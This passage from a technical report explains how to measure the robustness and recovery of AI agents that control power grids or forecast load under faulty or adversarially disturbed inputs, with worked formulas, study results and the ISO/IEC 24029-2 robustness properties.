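- **Random measurement faults** stand for broken meters and lost communication. Nobody chooses them, and they are as likely to strike an unimportant reading as an important one.
- **Small targeted errors** stand for tampering that gets past the operator's data checks. Each value stays close to the true one, but the combination of errors is one to which the agent reacts badly.
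- **A learned adversary** is a second AI that has practised disturbing the agent's inputs until it does so effectively. It stands for a capable attacker who has had many chances to rehearse, and it comes closer to a worst case than to an ordinary bad day.

### Reward, survival and reward per action

Let R₀ be the agent's total reward in the undisturbed run and R₁ its total reward in the disturbed run. Then

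reward lost = (R₀ − R₁) / R₀.

An agent that earns 1,000 points with correct data and 900 with disturbed data has lost 10 per cent. If R₀ is zero or negative, this percentage is not meaningful, and the operator should report the two totals without it. Totals can be negative. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, simulated a grid with 36 substations in which doing nothing earned an average total of −49.9 points.

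Survival compares the number of steps, S, that the grid completes before it fails or the episode ends:

survival = S₁ / S₀.

This indicator is easy to understand, but its average can hide very different risks. If the grid completes all 35 undisturbed episodes, a survival of about 95 per cent could mean that every disturbed episode ended a little early, or that 33 ran to the end and two failed almost at once.

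Results without disturbed inputs show how far related measures can diverge. One agent in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) survived 84.5 per cent of all steps on the 14-bus grid but completed only 70.8 per cent of its episodes. With a different set of permitted actions, survival rose to 94.0 per cent, but the share of steps with an overload also rose, from 0.010 to 0.015 per cent. Because survival figures alone would not reveal the extra overloads, the number of completed episodes and the share of overloaded steps should be reported alongside average survival. Both can be calculated from the same runs.

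The reward and survival indicators also overlap. If the agent earns about the same reward at every step and the grid fails a quarter of the way through, the agent loses about three quarters of its reward, even if it did well until then. A fall in both indicators may therefore count the same grid failure twice.

Reward per action adds information about effort. With A as the number of actions the agent takes,

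reward per action = R / A.

Suppose the agent earns 1,000 points with 50 switching actions on correct data, and 950 points with 95 actions on disturbed data. Its reward falls by only 5 per cent, but its reward per action halves from 20 to 10, and a dispatcher would have to assess and carry out nearly twice as many actions.

### Changes in the agent's advice

The share of decisions changed is

steps at which the disturbed data lead to a different action / all steps compared.

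To calculate this indicator properly, the tester gives the agent both the true and the disturbed readings for the same moment and compares the actions it chooses. Comparing step 500 of an undisturbed run with step 500 of a disturbed run is less reliable, because an earlier mistake may have left the two grids in different configurations, where different actions can be correct.

Connecting a line to the wrong busbar is a smaller change to an action than switching at a different substation. Tjhay and colleagues therefore score how similar the new action is to the original, using both the individual changes and the substations where they occur.

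Suppose that with correct data the agent recommends connecting line A and line B to busbar 2 of a substation. With disturbed data it recommends connecting line A to busbar 2 and line B to busbar 1. The settings for line A match completely, which counts as 1. For line B, the two actions concern the same line but choose different busbars, which counts as 0.5. The scores are

similarity of changes = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

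similarity of substations = 1, because both actions concern the same one

overall similarity = (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875.

The operator should average this similarity score over the changed decisions only. Unchanged decisions score 1, so including them can hide a poor result. For example, if 5 per cent of decisions change and their average similarity is only 0.4, the average over all decisions is still 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97.

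The last of these indicators is the vulnerability of each input, which shows where a false reading is most likely to alter the advice. In its simplest form,

vulnerability of an input = decisions changed while it is disturbed / steps at which it is disturbed.

Suppose a tester disturbs the flow reading on one line for 200 steps and the decision changes at 30 of them. The vulnerability of that reading is 15 per cent. If disturbing a load reading for 200 steps changes only two decisions, that reading's vulnerability is 1 per cent. An operator with money for one backup meter should probably use it to measure the line's flow.

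The calculation is only this simple if the tester disturbs one input at a time. When ten readings are wrong together and the decision changes, the calculation counts all ten as causes. But testing inputs one at a time can miss failures, because an agent may cope with an error in either of two meters by relying on the other, then fail when both are wrong. An operator that has the resources should test single inputs first, then combinations that could plausibly fail together, such as all the meters that share a communication link.

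### Results for the 14-bus agent

When the probability of random measurement faults was 20 per cent, survival was about 95 per cent of its undisturbed level. Under the learned adversary, reward, survival and reward per action all fell below 30 per cent. The same agent on the same grid could therefore look robust or fragile depending on whether the errors were random or chosen by the adversary.

Tjhay and colleagues limited deliberate manipulations to 10 per cent of each value, whereas a random fault could set a reading to zero. The smaller manipulations still did more damage because the adversary had learned which errors mattered. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) reports a similar result for voltage-control agents on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid. Of the two types of deliberate disturbance it tested, one degraded the agent more even though its changes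 were less than half as large. That comparison used the agent's own estimate of how valuable its actions were, so it is weaker evidence than an actual fall in grid performance.

Operators should not average the 95 per cent and the figure below 30 per cent, because they measure different things. Random faults occur all the time on a real grid, and operators can estimate their frequency from maintenance records. Nobody has a comparable record of how often skilled attackers gain access to the data, so the adversary's result measures the damage if one does, but not how likely that is.

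The number of changed decisions ranged from 1.7 to 53.4 per 1,000 steps across the disturbances. At five minutes a step, that is one changed decision about every 49 hours at the low end and one about every 94 minutes at the high end. A dispatcher might well catch one odd recommendation every two days, but it is much harder to catch 15 a day mixed in with sound ones.

Even the higher figure leaves almost 95 per cent of decisions unchanged, but a share taken over all steps may understate the effect of the disturbance. An agent normally does nothing while the grid is lightly loaded, and most disturbances will not change that. Suppose action is needed at only 60 of 1,000 steps, and the disturbed data change the decision at 50 of those 60. The share of decisions changed is 5 per cent over all steps, but 83 per cent over the steps where action is needed. The operator should report both shares.

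Tjhay and colleagues do not settle which indicator values would be acceptable. They also measured how the agent's performance recovers after a disturbance, which requires separate indicators.

### Cases that mislead the indicators

A changed decision can be as good as the original. For example, suppose a substation has four lines, all connected to busbar 1. One action moves lines A and B to busbar 2, and another moves lines C and D. Either way, A and B end up on one busbar and C and D on the other, so the two actions have the same electrical effect. Yet they share no individual change. Their similarity is 0 for changes and 1 for substations, or 0.5 overall.

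In the earlier pair of actions, which scored 0.875, one action put lines A and B on the same busbar and the other separated them. That difference could determine whether the action relieves an overload. The similarity score ranks this case and the earlier one in the wrong order because it compares the instructions rather than their effects.

The tester can correct this by simulating both actions from the true state of the grid and, as in replay, treating small differences in the highest line loading as ties. This takes more computing time, but only for the changed decisions, which would number at most a few hundred in a full episode at the rates Tjhay and colleagues measured.

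The opposite case, in which the decision stays the same but is now wrong, is more dangerous. Suppose a meter freezes at 80 per cent of the line's limit while the true loading climbs to 110 per cent, and the agent continues to do nothing. A monitoring program that compares each recommendation with the previous one will report no change. Detecting the error requires comparing the agent's decision with the one it would have made on the true reading.

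Comparing an agent's actions step by step in disturbed and undisturbed runs can miss errors. If a false reading at step 100 led to a bad switching action, a line may be overloaded at step 500 of the disturbed run but not of the undisturbed one. An agent that does nothing at step 500 in both runs appears consistent, although doing nothing is right only in the undisturbed run. Even when the agent makes the same decision on true and disturbed readings of the same moment, that decision may be a poor one given the true readings.

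Reward per action can also rise when the data get worse. Tjhay and colleagues recorded values above 120 per cent of the undisturbed level when inputs were disturbed. Suppose an agent normally earns 1,000 points with 50 actions, or 20 per action. With disturbed readings, it misses some overloads, takes only 36 actions and earns 900 points. Its reward per action rises to 25, or 125 per cent of the original, even though it has lost a tenth of its reward by failing to act. The indicator is undefined for an agent that takes no actions, because the denominator is zero.

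Such a rise can be real, however. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, a rule-based controller sometimes kept the grid running longer with imperfect load data than with the true values. The rule didn't account for how full the grid's storage was, and the errors happened to leave more room in it for a later surplus of power. Hu and colleagues conclude that the run with true data is a benchmark for performance with accurate information, not for the best possible control. If any indicator improves under disturbance, the operator should first check whether total reward and survival improved too. If they did, the system probably uses correct data poorly, and that weakness is worth fixing.

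### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

Part 2 of the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) offers a more general vocabulary for these indicators. It defines stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, and explains how to prove these properties with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that cover every possible input in a stated range (the "domain") rather than a sample.

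**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. The share of decisions changed is the closest match among Tjhay and colleagues' indicators. However, a stability criterion has to hold over the whole domain, not just for a set of test cases. For example, a criterion might require that no error of up to 10 per cent in the readings changes the agent's decision. Running 35 episodes without a changed decision would not prove that the agent meets this criterion, although a single changed decision would disprove it.

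The standard also requires some prior knowledge of the correct output, and recommends stability for areas where the right answer should stay much the same. That condition matters on a grid, where a rise in a line's true loading from 95 to 105 per cent may change the correct decision from doing nothing to switching. A stable output would then be a fault. The frozen meter in the earlier example likewise produces stable but wrong output.

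**Sensitivity** is how much the output varies when the inputs change. The standard describes it as well suited to models that estimate a quantity, so it fits load forecasting better than switching. An operator could require, for example, that a 1 °C error in the temperature forecast change the load forecast by no more than 20 MW. For switching agents, the similarity score has a comparable role because it measures how much the advice changed, not just whether it changed.

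A note in the published standard describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when the input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition it accompanies. The published wording is probably a mistake, because ISO/IEC's 2022 draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes.

**Relevance** is about how the inputs rank in importance. Vulnerability scores give a ranking, though only for the disturbances tested, and engineers can check whether it makes sense. If advice about an overloaded line in the north depends mostly on a load reading far to the south, the agent may have learned a coincidence from its training data. It may also have learned a real relationship, since a distant load can strongly affect a line's flow. ISO/IEC expects experts to disagree about such cases and advises agreeing beforehand on how to resolve disagreements, such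 as by a vote.

**Reachability** is whether a system that acts repeatedly on its surroundings can enter a given set of states, including failures it must avoid. For a grid agent, the obvious failure is a blackout, and the closest indicator is survival. When what happens next depends partly on chance, reachability becomes a probability. Two blackouts in 35 episodes would give an estimated blackout probability of about 6 per cent for the starting situations and disturbances tested.

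Reward has no direct counterpart among the four. Because all of these indicators come from samples, they are closer to the statistical methods in the draft third part of the ISO/IEC standard than to the formal proofs in the second part.

The standard's definitions apply to neural networks, but some control-room tools do not contain any. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, extends the properties to rule systems, decision trees and statistical models in its non-binding guide to robustness. Its example of a local test, which explores inputs close to known cases, uses software that detects false reports. The tester replaces 5 per cent of the words in each report at random and checks whether the classification stays the same. A grid operator could similarly change a few readings in an archived situation and run the tool again. This would work even for a tool that searches through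 topologies without a trained model.

### Other agents and larger grids

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that random errors do limited damage. The study used the layout of a real German low-voltage grid with simulated future load and generation. Its system first determines whether a limit is being violated and, if so, reduces the output of solar panels or the consumption of heat pumps and car chargers. It can monitor and control only 10 per cent of the connection points.

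With accurate data, the system cut the total size of the violations by 98.9 per cent. With measurement noise based on the manufacturer's stated uncertainty, it still cut the total by 98.8 per cent, but the first-stage detector missed 15 violations instead of 4. The misses barely affected the total, probably because most misclassified cases lay close to the limit. An operator monitoring only the total would not have noticed the increase in missed violations.

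An inaccurate model of the grid did far more harm than noise. Hoppe and colleagues trained a second version on a grid whose line parameters contained random errors, typically of about 5 per cent, and tested it on the original grid. It cut violations by only 79.6 per cent and missed 119 of them. Some violation remained in 301 cases, compared with 60 for the version trained on accurate parameters. Because the error is in the training data rather than the live inputs, none of the indicators for disturbed readings would detect it. The size of the effect is uncertain because it seems to come from a single set of random parameter errors, which happened to make voltages look better than they were. Another set might bias the system in the other direction.

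Hu and colleagues found that imperfect data can do much more damage. In 15 paired scenarios, their rule-based controller kept the grid running for an average of 2,540 steps with the true loads, but only 1,337 with an uncorrected load forecast. With the forecast, it therefore lasted 53 per cent as long, compared with about 95 per cent for the 14-bus agent under random faults.

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Hu and colleagues multiplied all 37 loads by the same varying factor, so the forecast was too high or too low everywhere at once. The typical error was 7.1 MW per load. If the errors had been independent, they would have partly cancelled, and the error in the total would have been about

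7.1 × √37 = 43 MW.

The actual figure was 151 MW. An unforecast cold spell would cause this kind of shared error because it raises demand across a whole region. An operator that tests only with independent meter faults will underestimate the risk from shared errors.

Hu and colleagues also tested a filter that combines the load forecast with noisy measurements. It reduced the error in total load by 21 per cent, and average survival rose by 69 per cent. Modestly better data can therefore greatly improve the outcome, at least for a controller that depends heavily on those data.

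How much it depends on them varies with the controller's design. In a second simulation of the same network, Hu and colleagues compared a simple rule with trained agents and capped every run at 3,000 steps. The average number of steps survived was as follows.

| Load data supplied | Simple rule | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 679 | 3,000 |
| Forecast corrected by the filter | 1,627 | 3,000 |
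| True loads | 2,106 | 3,000 |

The training reward penalised letting the storage become too full or too empty, which gave the agents an incentive to keep some in reserve. The rule had no such incentive, but when Hu and colleagues added storage management to a rule with true load data, it also reached 3,000 steps every time.

Survival was 100 per cent for the trained agents whatever data they received, so it was useless as an indicator. Reward, however, was higher with the corrected forecast than with the uncorrected one, and the advantage grew when the loads became more uncertain than in training. An operator whose survival figure is 100 per cent should therefore use a more sensitive measure or make the test harder.

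On difficult grids the problem is reversed, because an agent's score with correct data can be too low to fall much further. In *RL2Grid*, a plain agent had an average survival rate of 0.74 on a 14-bus task but only 0.06 on a harder 36-bus task. A small loss under disturbance on the harder task would be little evidence of robustness, as with the forecaster that always predicts 700 MW.

*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) covers grids of up to 118 buses and includes an adversarial opponent, but that opponent represents extreme outside events and does not falsify the agent's readings. Hu and colleagues and Hoppe and colleagues did not use a learned adversary either. The collapse below 30 per cent therefore comes from one agent on a small grid. It shows that such a collapse is possible, but gives no reliable estimate of how far a different agent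 on a national grid would fall.

### Sample size and repeated tests

Tjhay and colleagues report no confidence intervals, which would show how much their figures might change with other episodes. Their 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps contain up to about 280,000 steps, but the effective sample size is much closer to 35 because steps within an episode are not independent. If a grid collapses early in an episode, one bad decision accounts for thousands of lost steps.

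Suppose two of the 35 episodes end in a blackout. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true blackout rate runs from about 2 to 19 per cent, which is too wide for a decision about a real control room. Simulating more episodes would narrow the interval and would take little compute. The 14-bus environment in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, for example, contains 1,004 scenarios of 8,064 steps. Many studies use fewer episodes than Tjhay and colleagues, and the study with the 118-bus grid reserved only five, each a week long.

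For paired runs, the operator should calculate the loss for each episode and then a confidence interval for the average loss. Comparing runs of the same episode removes the variation that arises because some episodes are hard with any data. A simple way to estimate the interval is to draw 35 losses at random from the 35 observed, allowing repeats, and calculate their average. After this is repeated several thousand times, the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

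Testing one agent over more episodes cannot show whether another agent trained by the same method would behave the same way, because training involves chance. Hoppe and colleagues note that other training runs gave different trade-offs between remaining violations and unnecessary cuts. Hu and colleagues trained five agents independently, and *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) ran each of its approaches five times and plotted the standard deviation. Its agents varied less when an opponent was present during training, which the paper presents as a sign of more robust policies. However, low variation between training runs does not show robustness to false readings, because five agents can all be fragile in the same way.

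This matters less to an operator that has bought one fixed version, since it only needs to know about that version. It matters again after every retraining, when the operator should repeat the test with the same episodes and random faults so that any difference in the results comes from the new version.

The learned adversary was trained against the old version, so its attacks target that version's weaknesses. If the new version survives 70 per cent of steps under these attacks and the old one survived 30 per cent, the new version may be more robust, or it may just have different weaknesses that the attacks miss. To make the comparison fair, the tester has to train a new adversary against the new version, with the same amount of training as the first.

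## Indicators of degradation and recovery over time

A total or average over a run does not show whether an AI failed badly for a few minutes or slightly for an hour. Suppose an agent normally earns a reward of 10 at each five-minute step. In one 20-step run, its reward drops to 5 and returns to 10 within 25 minutes. In another, it stays at 9 for 13 steps. Both runs can average 9.35, but the dispatcher would have to react at once to the first failure and might reasonably leave the second for the next shift. To tell them apart, an operator has to plot performance against time and measure the shape of the curve.

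### The performance curve

Engineers already use resilience curves to study how infrastructure responds to disasters. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces these curves to 2003 work by Bruneau and colleagues on communities hit by earthquakes. In the original model, performance drops instantly after a shock and immediately starts to recover, so the lost performance forms a triangle on the graph.

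Paul, Poudyal and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience assessment and planning in power distribution systems*, object that the triangle captures only the recovery, not how fast performance falls or how long it stays low before recovery begins. The position paper *Climate resilience metrics for electricity grids* (2024), from E.DSO, an association of European grid operators, includes a separate degraded state between the event and the start of restoration.

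Many engineers call a graph of degradation and recovery over time a "resilience curve". *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" instead, because the vertical axis usually shows performance. For a grid, that might be the number of customers with power or the load supplied.

For an AI system, the vertical axis has to show the quality of the AI's own output, because a strong grid can perform well even when the AI's advice is bad. One possible measure is a switching agent's reward at each step. For a forecaster, the operator can plot the error, which inverts the curve because a higher error is worse. For forecaster A in the earlier example, a three-hour failure of the temperature feed would add 290 × 3 = 870 MWh of error.

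Tjhay and colleagues apply the idea to grid agents using paired runs, with the undisturbed run as the baseline at every step. Their wider project, AI4REALNET, also measures resilience by recovery after a perturbation. According to CORDIS, its evaluation framework has 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios.

### Measuring one fall

Suppose the undisturbed run earns 10 at every step, while the disturbed run earns 10, 8, 5, 6, 8 and 10. In their simplest form, the recovery indicators are as follows.

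| Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation time | Steps from the last normal value to the lowest value | 2 steps |
| Restorative time | Steps from the lowest value to the return to baseline | 3 steps |
| Lowest performance | Lowest disturbed value / undisturbed value at that step | 5 / 10 = 50% |
| Highest later performance | Highest disturbed value after the low point / undisturbed value at that step | 10 / 10 = 100% |
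| Loss area | Sum of (undisturbed − disturbed) over all steps | 0 + 2 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 13 |
| State similarity | Matching grid settings / all grid settings compared | Needs grid data |

The run that stays at 9 for 13 steps also has a loss area of 13, but its lowest performance is 90 per cent. Runs with equal loss areas can do different amounts of harm. A slightly worse choice of topology for an hour may do almost no harm, whereas a deep failure may last only ten minutes and still give protection equipment enough time to disconnect an overloaded line.

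The shallow run also shows that the definitions are ambiguous when the lowest value repeats. Its lowest value occurs 13 times, so the restorative time is 13 steps if counted from the first occurrence and one step if counted from the last. A simple solution is to report the time spent at the lowest value separately. The shallow run then has one step of degradation, 12 at the lowest value and one of recovery.

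Highest later performance matters when recovery is incomplete. If the disturbed run had levelled off at 8, this indicator would be 80 per cent and the restorative time would be undefined, because the agent would never have returned to its baseline.

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, adds rates of change to measures of depth, duration and area. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) makes a similar division and calls the rates "angle-based" metrics because they are slopes of the curve. In the worked series, performance falls by 2.5 points per step and recovers by about 1.7. These rates can be calculated from the depth and the times taken to fall and recover, so they add no information about a single fall. They are still useful for setting alarms, because a fall that reaches its lowest point in ten minutes leaves a dispatcher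 little time to intervene.

A disturbed run can also do better than the undisturbed one, and these gains can cancel losses in the loss area. If the undisturbed value stays at 10 and the disturbed values are 10, 8, 12 and 10, the loss of 2 and the gain of 2 give an area of zero. An operator that wants to know about failures should add up only the losses and report any gains separately.

### When performance recovers before the grid does

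State similarity measures how alike the grid's states are in the two runs. For example, if 45 of 50 connections are on the same busbar in both, the similarity is 90 per cent. This measure can reveal a problem that the reward no longer shows. Suppose a false reading leads an agent to move two lines to the wrong busbar in the afternoon. The reward returns to normal in the evening because demand falls, but the lines are still on the wrong busbar when demand rises the next morning.

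Two topologies can work equally well, so a low similarity is not a fault in itself. As with changed decisions, a tester should simulate both states under the next day's expected load before calling the difference harmful.

Two agents can also recover equally fast with very different amounts of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes a "recovery cost" for AI agents that act in a physical environment. It measures the extra work an agent needs to return to acceptable performance, relative to the work it still had to do when the disturbance began. On a grid, the simplest equivalent is the number of extra switching actions between the fall in performance and the recovery. Two agents may both have a restorative time of three steps, but if one needs a single action and the other needs six, a dispatcher would have to check and carry out six times as many actions for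 the second.

### Where a fall starts and ends

Real outage records rarely contain a single decline followed by a separate recovery. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (Carrington, Dobson and Wang, 2020) found that outages and restorations generally overlap, so lines are still failing while crews repair others. The same can happen to an AI's inputs if a second meter fails before anyone has repaired the first.

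When faults overlap, it can be unclear how many degradations to count. Suppose the baseline is 10 and the observed values are 10, 6, 9, 5 and 10. If recovery requires a full return to 10, there is one degradation lasting four steps. If a return to 90 per cent of the baseline is enough, there are two. The total loss area is 10 under both rules, so it depends less on the counting rule than the number and duration of degradations do.

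The choice of end point can change the measured duration many times over. Dobson (2023), in *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events*, describes a typical event on the North American transmission grid, using parameters that *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) estimated from outage records for 2015 to 2021. In this event, 14 outages occur over 2.7 hours, and the first restoration comes after about half an hour. Dobson's formulas then give three quite different durations, all counted from the first restoration:

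- Half of the outages are over after about 5 hours.
- The average restoration takes about 17 hours.
- It takes about 67 hours to restore 95 per cent of them.

These figures describe damaged equipment, and software may recover much faster or slower. They still show why "the system recovered in five hours" is meaningless without a definition of recovery. For an AI, an operator might require performance to stay within 5 per cent of its baseline for a full hour. The 5 per cent margin means the operator need not wait for the last trace of the disturbance to disappear, and the one-hour requirement prevents a single good step from counting as recovery.

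Dobson also derives a simple formula for the area. When every outage counts equally,

area = number of outages × average time to repair.

Preventing 10 per cent of the outages therefore reduces the area as much as making every repair 10 per cent faster. An operator can use the same reasoning for an AI. If a forecaster has 40 degradations a year, each adding 20 MW of error for three hours, the annual loss area is

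40 × 20 × 3 = 2,400 MWh.

Preventing four of the falls would save 240 MWh, and so would ending each one 18 minutes sooner. If the falls vary in size, the operator should add up their areas instead of multiplying the averages. Deep falls may last longer than shallow ones, in which case the product of the averages is too low.

### Recovery results for the 14-bus agent

Tjhay and colleagues measured recovery in the same Grid2Op simulations they used to measure robustness. The learned adversary cut survival to below 30 per cent but caused the fewest degradations, 0.38 per 1,000 steps. Ranking disturbances by the frequency of degradations alone would therefore rate the most dangerous one as the mildest.

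Early failure probably explains at least part of the contradiction, though this is an inference from the figures that the experiment didn't test. Once the grid has collapsed, the agent can't have any further degradations in that episode, and the collapse itself has no recovery time. The hardest periods of an episode may also come after the collapse, which would leave them out of the recovery statistics.

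Average restorative time can make an agent look better than it is, because it leaves out disturbances from which the agent never recovers. In a hypothetical comparison, two agents each run through ten episodes, and every episode contains a mild disturbance followed by a severe one. Agent P recovers from the mild disturbance in three steps and from the severe one in 15, so its average restorative time is nine steps. Agent Q also recovers from the mild disturbance in three steps, but the severe one always causes a blackout, so its average is three steps. Q therefore appears to recover three times as fast as P.

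The denominator can also distort the rate. Suppose an agent has three degradations and the grid fails after 2,400 of 8,064 planned steps. That is 1.25 degradations per 1,000 steps survived, but only 0.37 per 1,000 steps planned. The operator should divide by steps survived and report the number of blackouts next to the rate.

Even then, a low rate of degradations could also mean that the adversary caused a few long declines instead of many short ones. An agent whose performance falls once and never recovers has one degradation, while an agent whose performance falls and recovers ten times has ten. To find out which explanation is right, a tester could compare all the disturbances over only the steps that the grid survived in every run, and separately count the degradations that ended in failure.

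Another possible correction is to assign zero reward from the blackout to the planned end of the episode. This keeps the failure in the loss area but lets it dominate the result. With a baseline of 10 per step, a blackout after 2,400 steps would add 56,640 to the area, compared with 13 for the worked series. The agent's ordinary recoveries would not be visible in that total. It is better to report blackouts separately and calculate the area up to the failure.

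The loss area under random measurement faults is also hard to interpret because it did not rise consistently as faults became more likely. At five increasing fault probabilities, it was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78.

Chance may account for this. With only 35 episodes, a few very bad falls can dominate an average area. If the average is taken over episodes, one episode with an extra loss of 3,500 raises it by 100, which is as large as the difference between the highest and lowest of the five figures. Early failures may also have removed some of the worst periods at the higher probabilities. Survival under random faults was mostly above 90 per cent, however, so this effect should be much weaker than under the adversary. The figures therefore do not establish that the agent copes better with frequent faults than with occasional ones.

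*Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that one performance curve describes the outcome of one event, while a set of curves reveals more about a system's general capacity to cope. For a grid agent, the set should include different faults, seasons and load levels, and the tester should publish the spread of results as well as the average. Carrington and colleagues similarly calculate a restoration time for grid outages that the utility can be 95 per cent confident of not exceeding. A dispatcher deciding whether to wait for an AI to recover would find such an upper limit more useful than an average.

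### Dating the start in live operation

A live system has no undisturbed run for comparison, so the operator has to estimate how it would have performed without the fault. *Causal resilience curves* describes the most common baseline, the performance level just before the disruption. This works poorly for a load forecaster whose error is normally 5 MW at 03:00 and 15 MW at noon. If a feed failed briefly at 03:00, a normal error at noon would look three times too high. The score expected under current conditions is a better baseline because it accounts for the time of day and the weather.

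The operator also needs to record both when a fault began and when performance began to degrade. Suppose a temperature feed stops updating at 02:00, but the forecast stays accurate until the morning turns unusually cold at 06:00. Recording both times shows that someone had four hours to repair the feed before it did any harm.

Single errors vary too much to mark the start of degradation reliably. One workable rule is to date the start to the first of three consecutive errors above a set limit. With a limit of 15 MW and hourly errors of 11, 17, 12, 18, 22 and 25 MW, the degradation starts at the fourth hour, and the operator can confirm it at the sixth. The 17 MW error in the second hour does not count because the next error is below the limit.

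A rule that records a failure only when performance stays below 70 per cent of its baseline for three steps will miss shorter failures. In the worked series, performance halves but is below 70 per cent for only two steps, so the rule would not record the failure. The operator could add a second rule that counts any single value below 60 per cent of the baseline as a failure. The operator should set both rules before looking at the live results.

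An operator usually can't plot the error of switching advice live, but can reconstruct a performance curve afterwards by replay in a simulator. The simulator's own errors will affect that curve.

### Degradations that do not end

Some degradations are still under way when the operator writes its report, and leaving them out of the average makes recovery look faster than it is. Suppose four degradations ended after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and a fifth has lasted 48 hours so far. The four completed ones average 2.5 hours. Counting the fifth as 48 hours raises the average to 11.6 hours, and the true average must be higher because the fifth has not ended.

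The median is 3 hours whatever happens to the fifth case, so it is a better summary here. But the median alone would hide the two-day failure, so the operator should report that 80 per cent of degradations ended within four hours and that one remains open after 48. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can combine many open cases that began at different times. It uses the fact that each case has lasted *at least* a certain time.

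Drift often causes degradation that does not recover on its own, because the grid will not return to its earlier state. Retraining the model may restore its performance, but the operator should record this as a repair rather than a recovery. The operator should also not adopt the lower performance as a new baseline and then treat the degradation as resolved.

### Recovery by the model or rescue by an operator

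A performance curve can return to its baseline because the model coped with the fault, because the faulty data returned to normal, or because a dispatcher switched to another tool. The curve alone does not show which of these happened, and only the first is evidence that the AI itself can recover.

When a fault ends, performance may return to normal even if the model has not adapted. The random measurement faults in the Grid2Op tests lasted six steps on average, so an agent that returned to normal after six steps may only have started receiving correct data again. A tester can check this by keeping the fault in place for several hours. If performance improves during that time, either the agent has adapted to the faulty data or the grid has become easier to manage.

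*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics for AI agents, includes an indicator by Al Shikh and colleagues that counts only recoveries the agent makes autonomously:

multi-step task resilience = tasks with successful self-recovery / all multi-step tasks.

The numerator is right for this purpose, but dividing by all tasks penalises agents that seldom fail. Suppose one agent makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks and recovers in nine of them, while another makes errors in 60 and recovers in 40. The first scores 9 per cent and the second 40 per cent, although the first left one task unrecovered and the second left 20. Dividing by the number of tasks with an error gives 90 and 67 per cent, which ranks the agents correctly.

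A grid AI's self-recovery rate would be the share of its degradations in which performance returned while the fault was still present and nobody had intervened. For example, a system might degrade 20 times in a year. Five of these degradations end in self-recovery, nine end when the data feed comes back, four end when a dispatcher takes over, and two are still open. The self-recovery rate is 5 / 20 = 25 per cent, although the operator could truthfully report that 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent, were resolved.

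This classification depends on a timestamped log of manual overrides, restarts, data repairs and tool changes. Without one, the AI in a well-staffed control room will look resilient even when staff are responsible for its recovery.

A rescue also cuts the measurement short. If a dispatcher takes over after ten minutes, the operator knows only that the model had not recovered by then, so it should treat the case as still open. Recording ten minutes as the model's restorative time would measure how quickly the dispatcher took over. The operator can learn more by keeping the model in shadow operation after the takeover. A forecaster's later errors show directly when it recovered. The evidence is weaker for a switching agent, because the dispatcher's actions have changed the grid and may have given the agent an easier problem than the one it failed to solve.

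## Tracking inputs and errors in a live system

An operator can check a load-forecasting model's inputs and outputs as soon as it enters service, but has to wait for the true load before calculating an error. Suppose a model runs at noon and forecasts the next day's load at one substation for each of the 96 quarter-hours. Its frozen score is a daily mean error of 2.8 MW. Its daily errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 MW, so on most days the error is between 2.0 and 3.6 MW. The first full day of errors is available 36 hours after the first forecast, or later if the meter readings need correcting.

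### Checks before the true load is known

The simplest check is to count the inputs that arrived. The congestion-forecasting model that Kok and colleagues describe uses two weeks of past data for each prediction, which is 1,344 load readings at 15-minute resolution. If 40 are missing, the model still has 97 per cent of its load history, and scattered gaps would probably do little harm. But the 40 missing readings could also cover the last ten hours, which often matter most for the next forecast. The operator should therefore record the age of the newest reading as well as the share that arrived. It should also count the readings before any software fills the gaps, because a program that repeats the last known value will produce a complete file even when ten hours of readings are missing.

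A stuck meter passes this count too, so the operator also needs to check for long runs of identical readings. More elaborate methods are under development. The European GridData project plans to detect invalid sensor data in real time, according to INRIM, the Italian metrology institute that hosts the project's website. One method compares grid data with a profile that a machine-learning model learned from reliable data.

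Some faulty forecasts are obvious before anyone measures the load. If a substation can carry 120 MW and the model forecasts 900 MW, someone has probably mixed up units. A limit on how much the forecast can change between consecutive quarter-hours would also have caught the Danish forecasts in EnergyBench that dropped to zero at 11:00. Such checks catch only gross errors and would miss a forecast that is 8 MW too high.

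The share of forecasts that miss their deadline is a more informative measure of response time than the average. If 99 runs take 20 seconds and one takes 30 minutes, the average is only 38 seconds, even though one forecast came too late to use. NESO reports how often its national demand forecast for Great Britain is published late or not at all. It recorded no such cases in June 2026 and one in July, which it attributes to IT problems.

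### Comparing live inputs with the training data

Kok and colleagues want operators to continuously monitor the distribution of a model's inputs, but do not prescribe a test. A common choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

For example, the substation model might have been trained on 90 days of data and been live for 30 days. For each temperature, the operator calculates the share of training days at or below it and the share of live days at or below it, then subtracts one share from the other.

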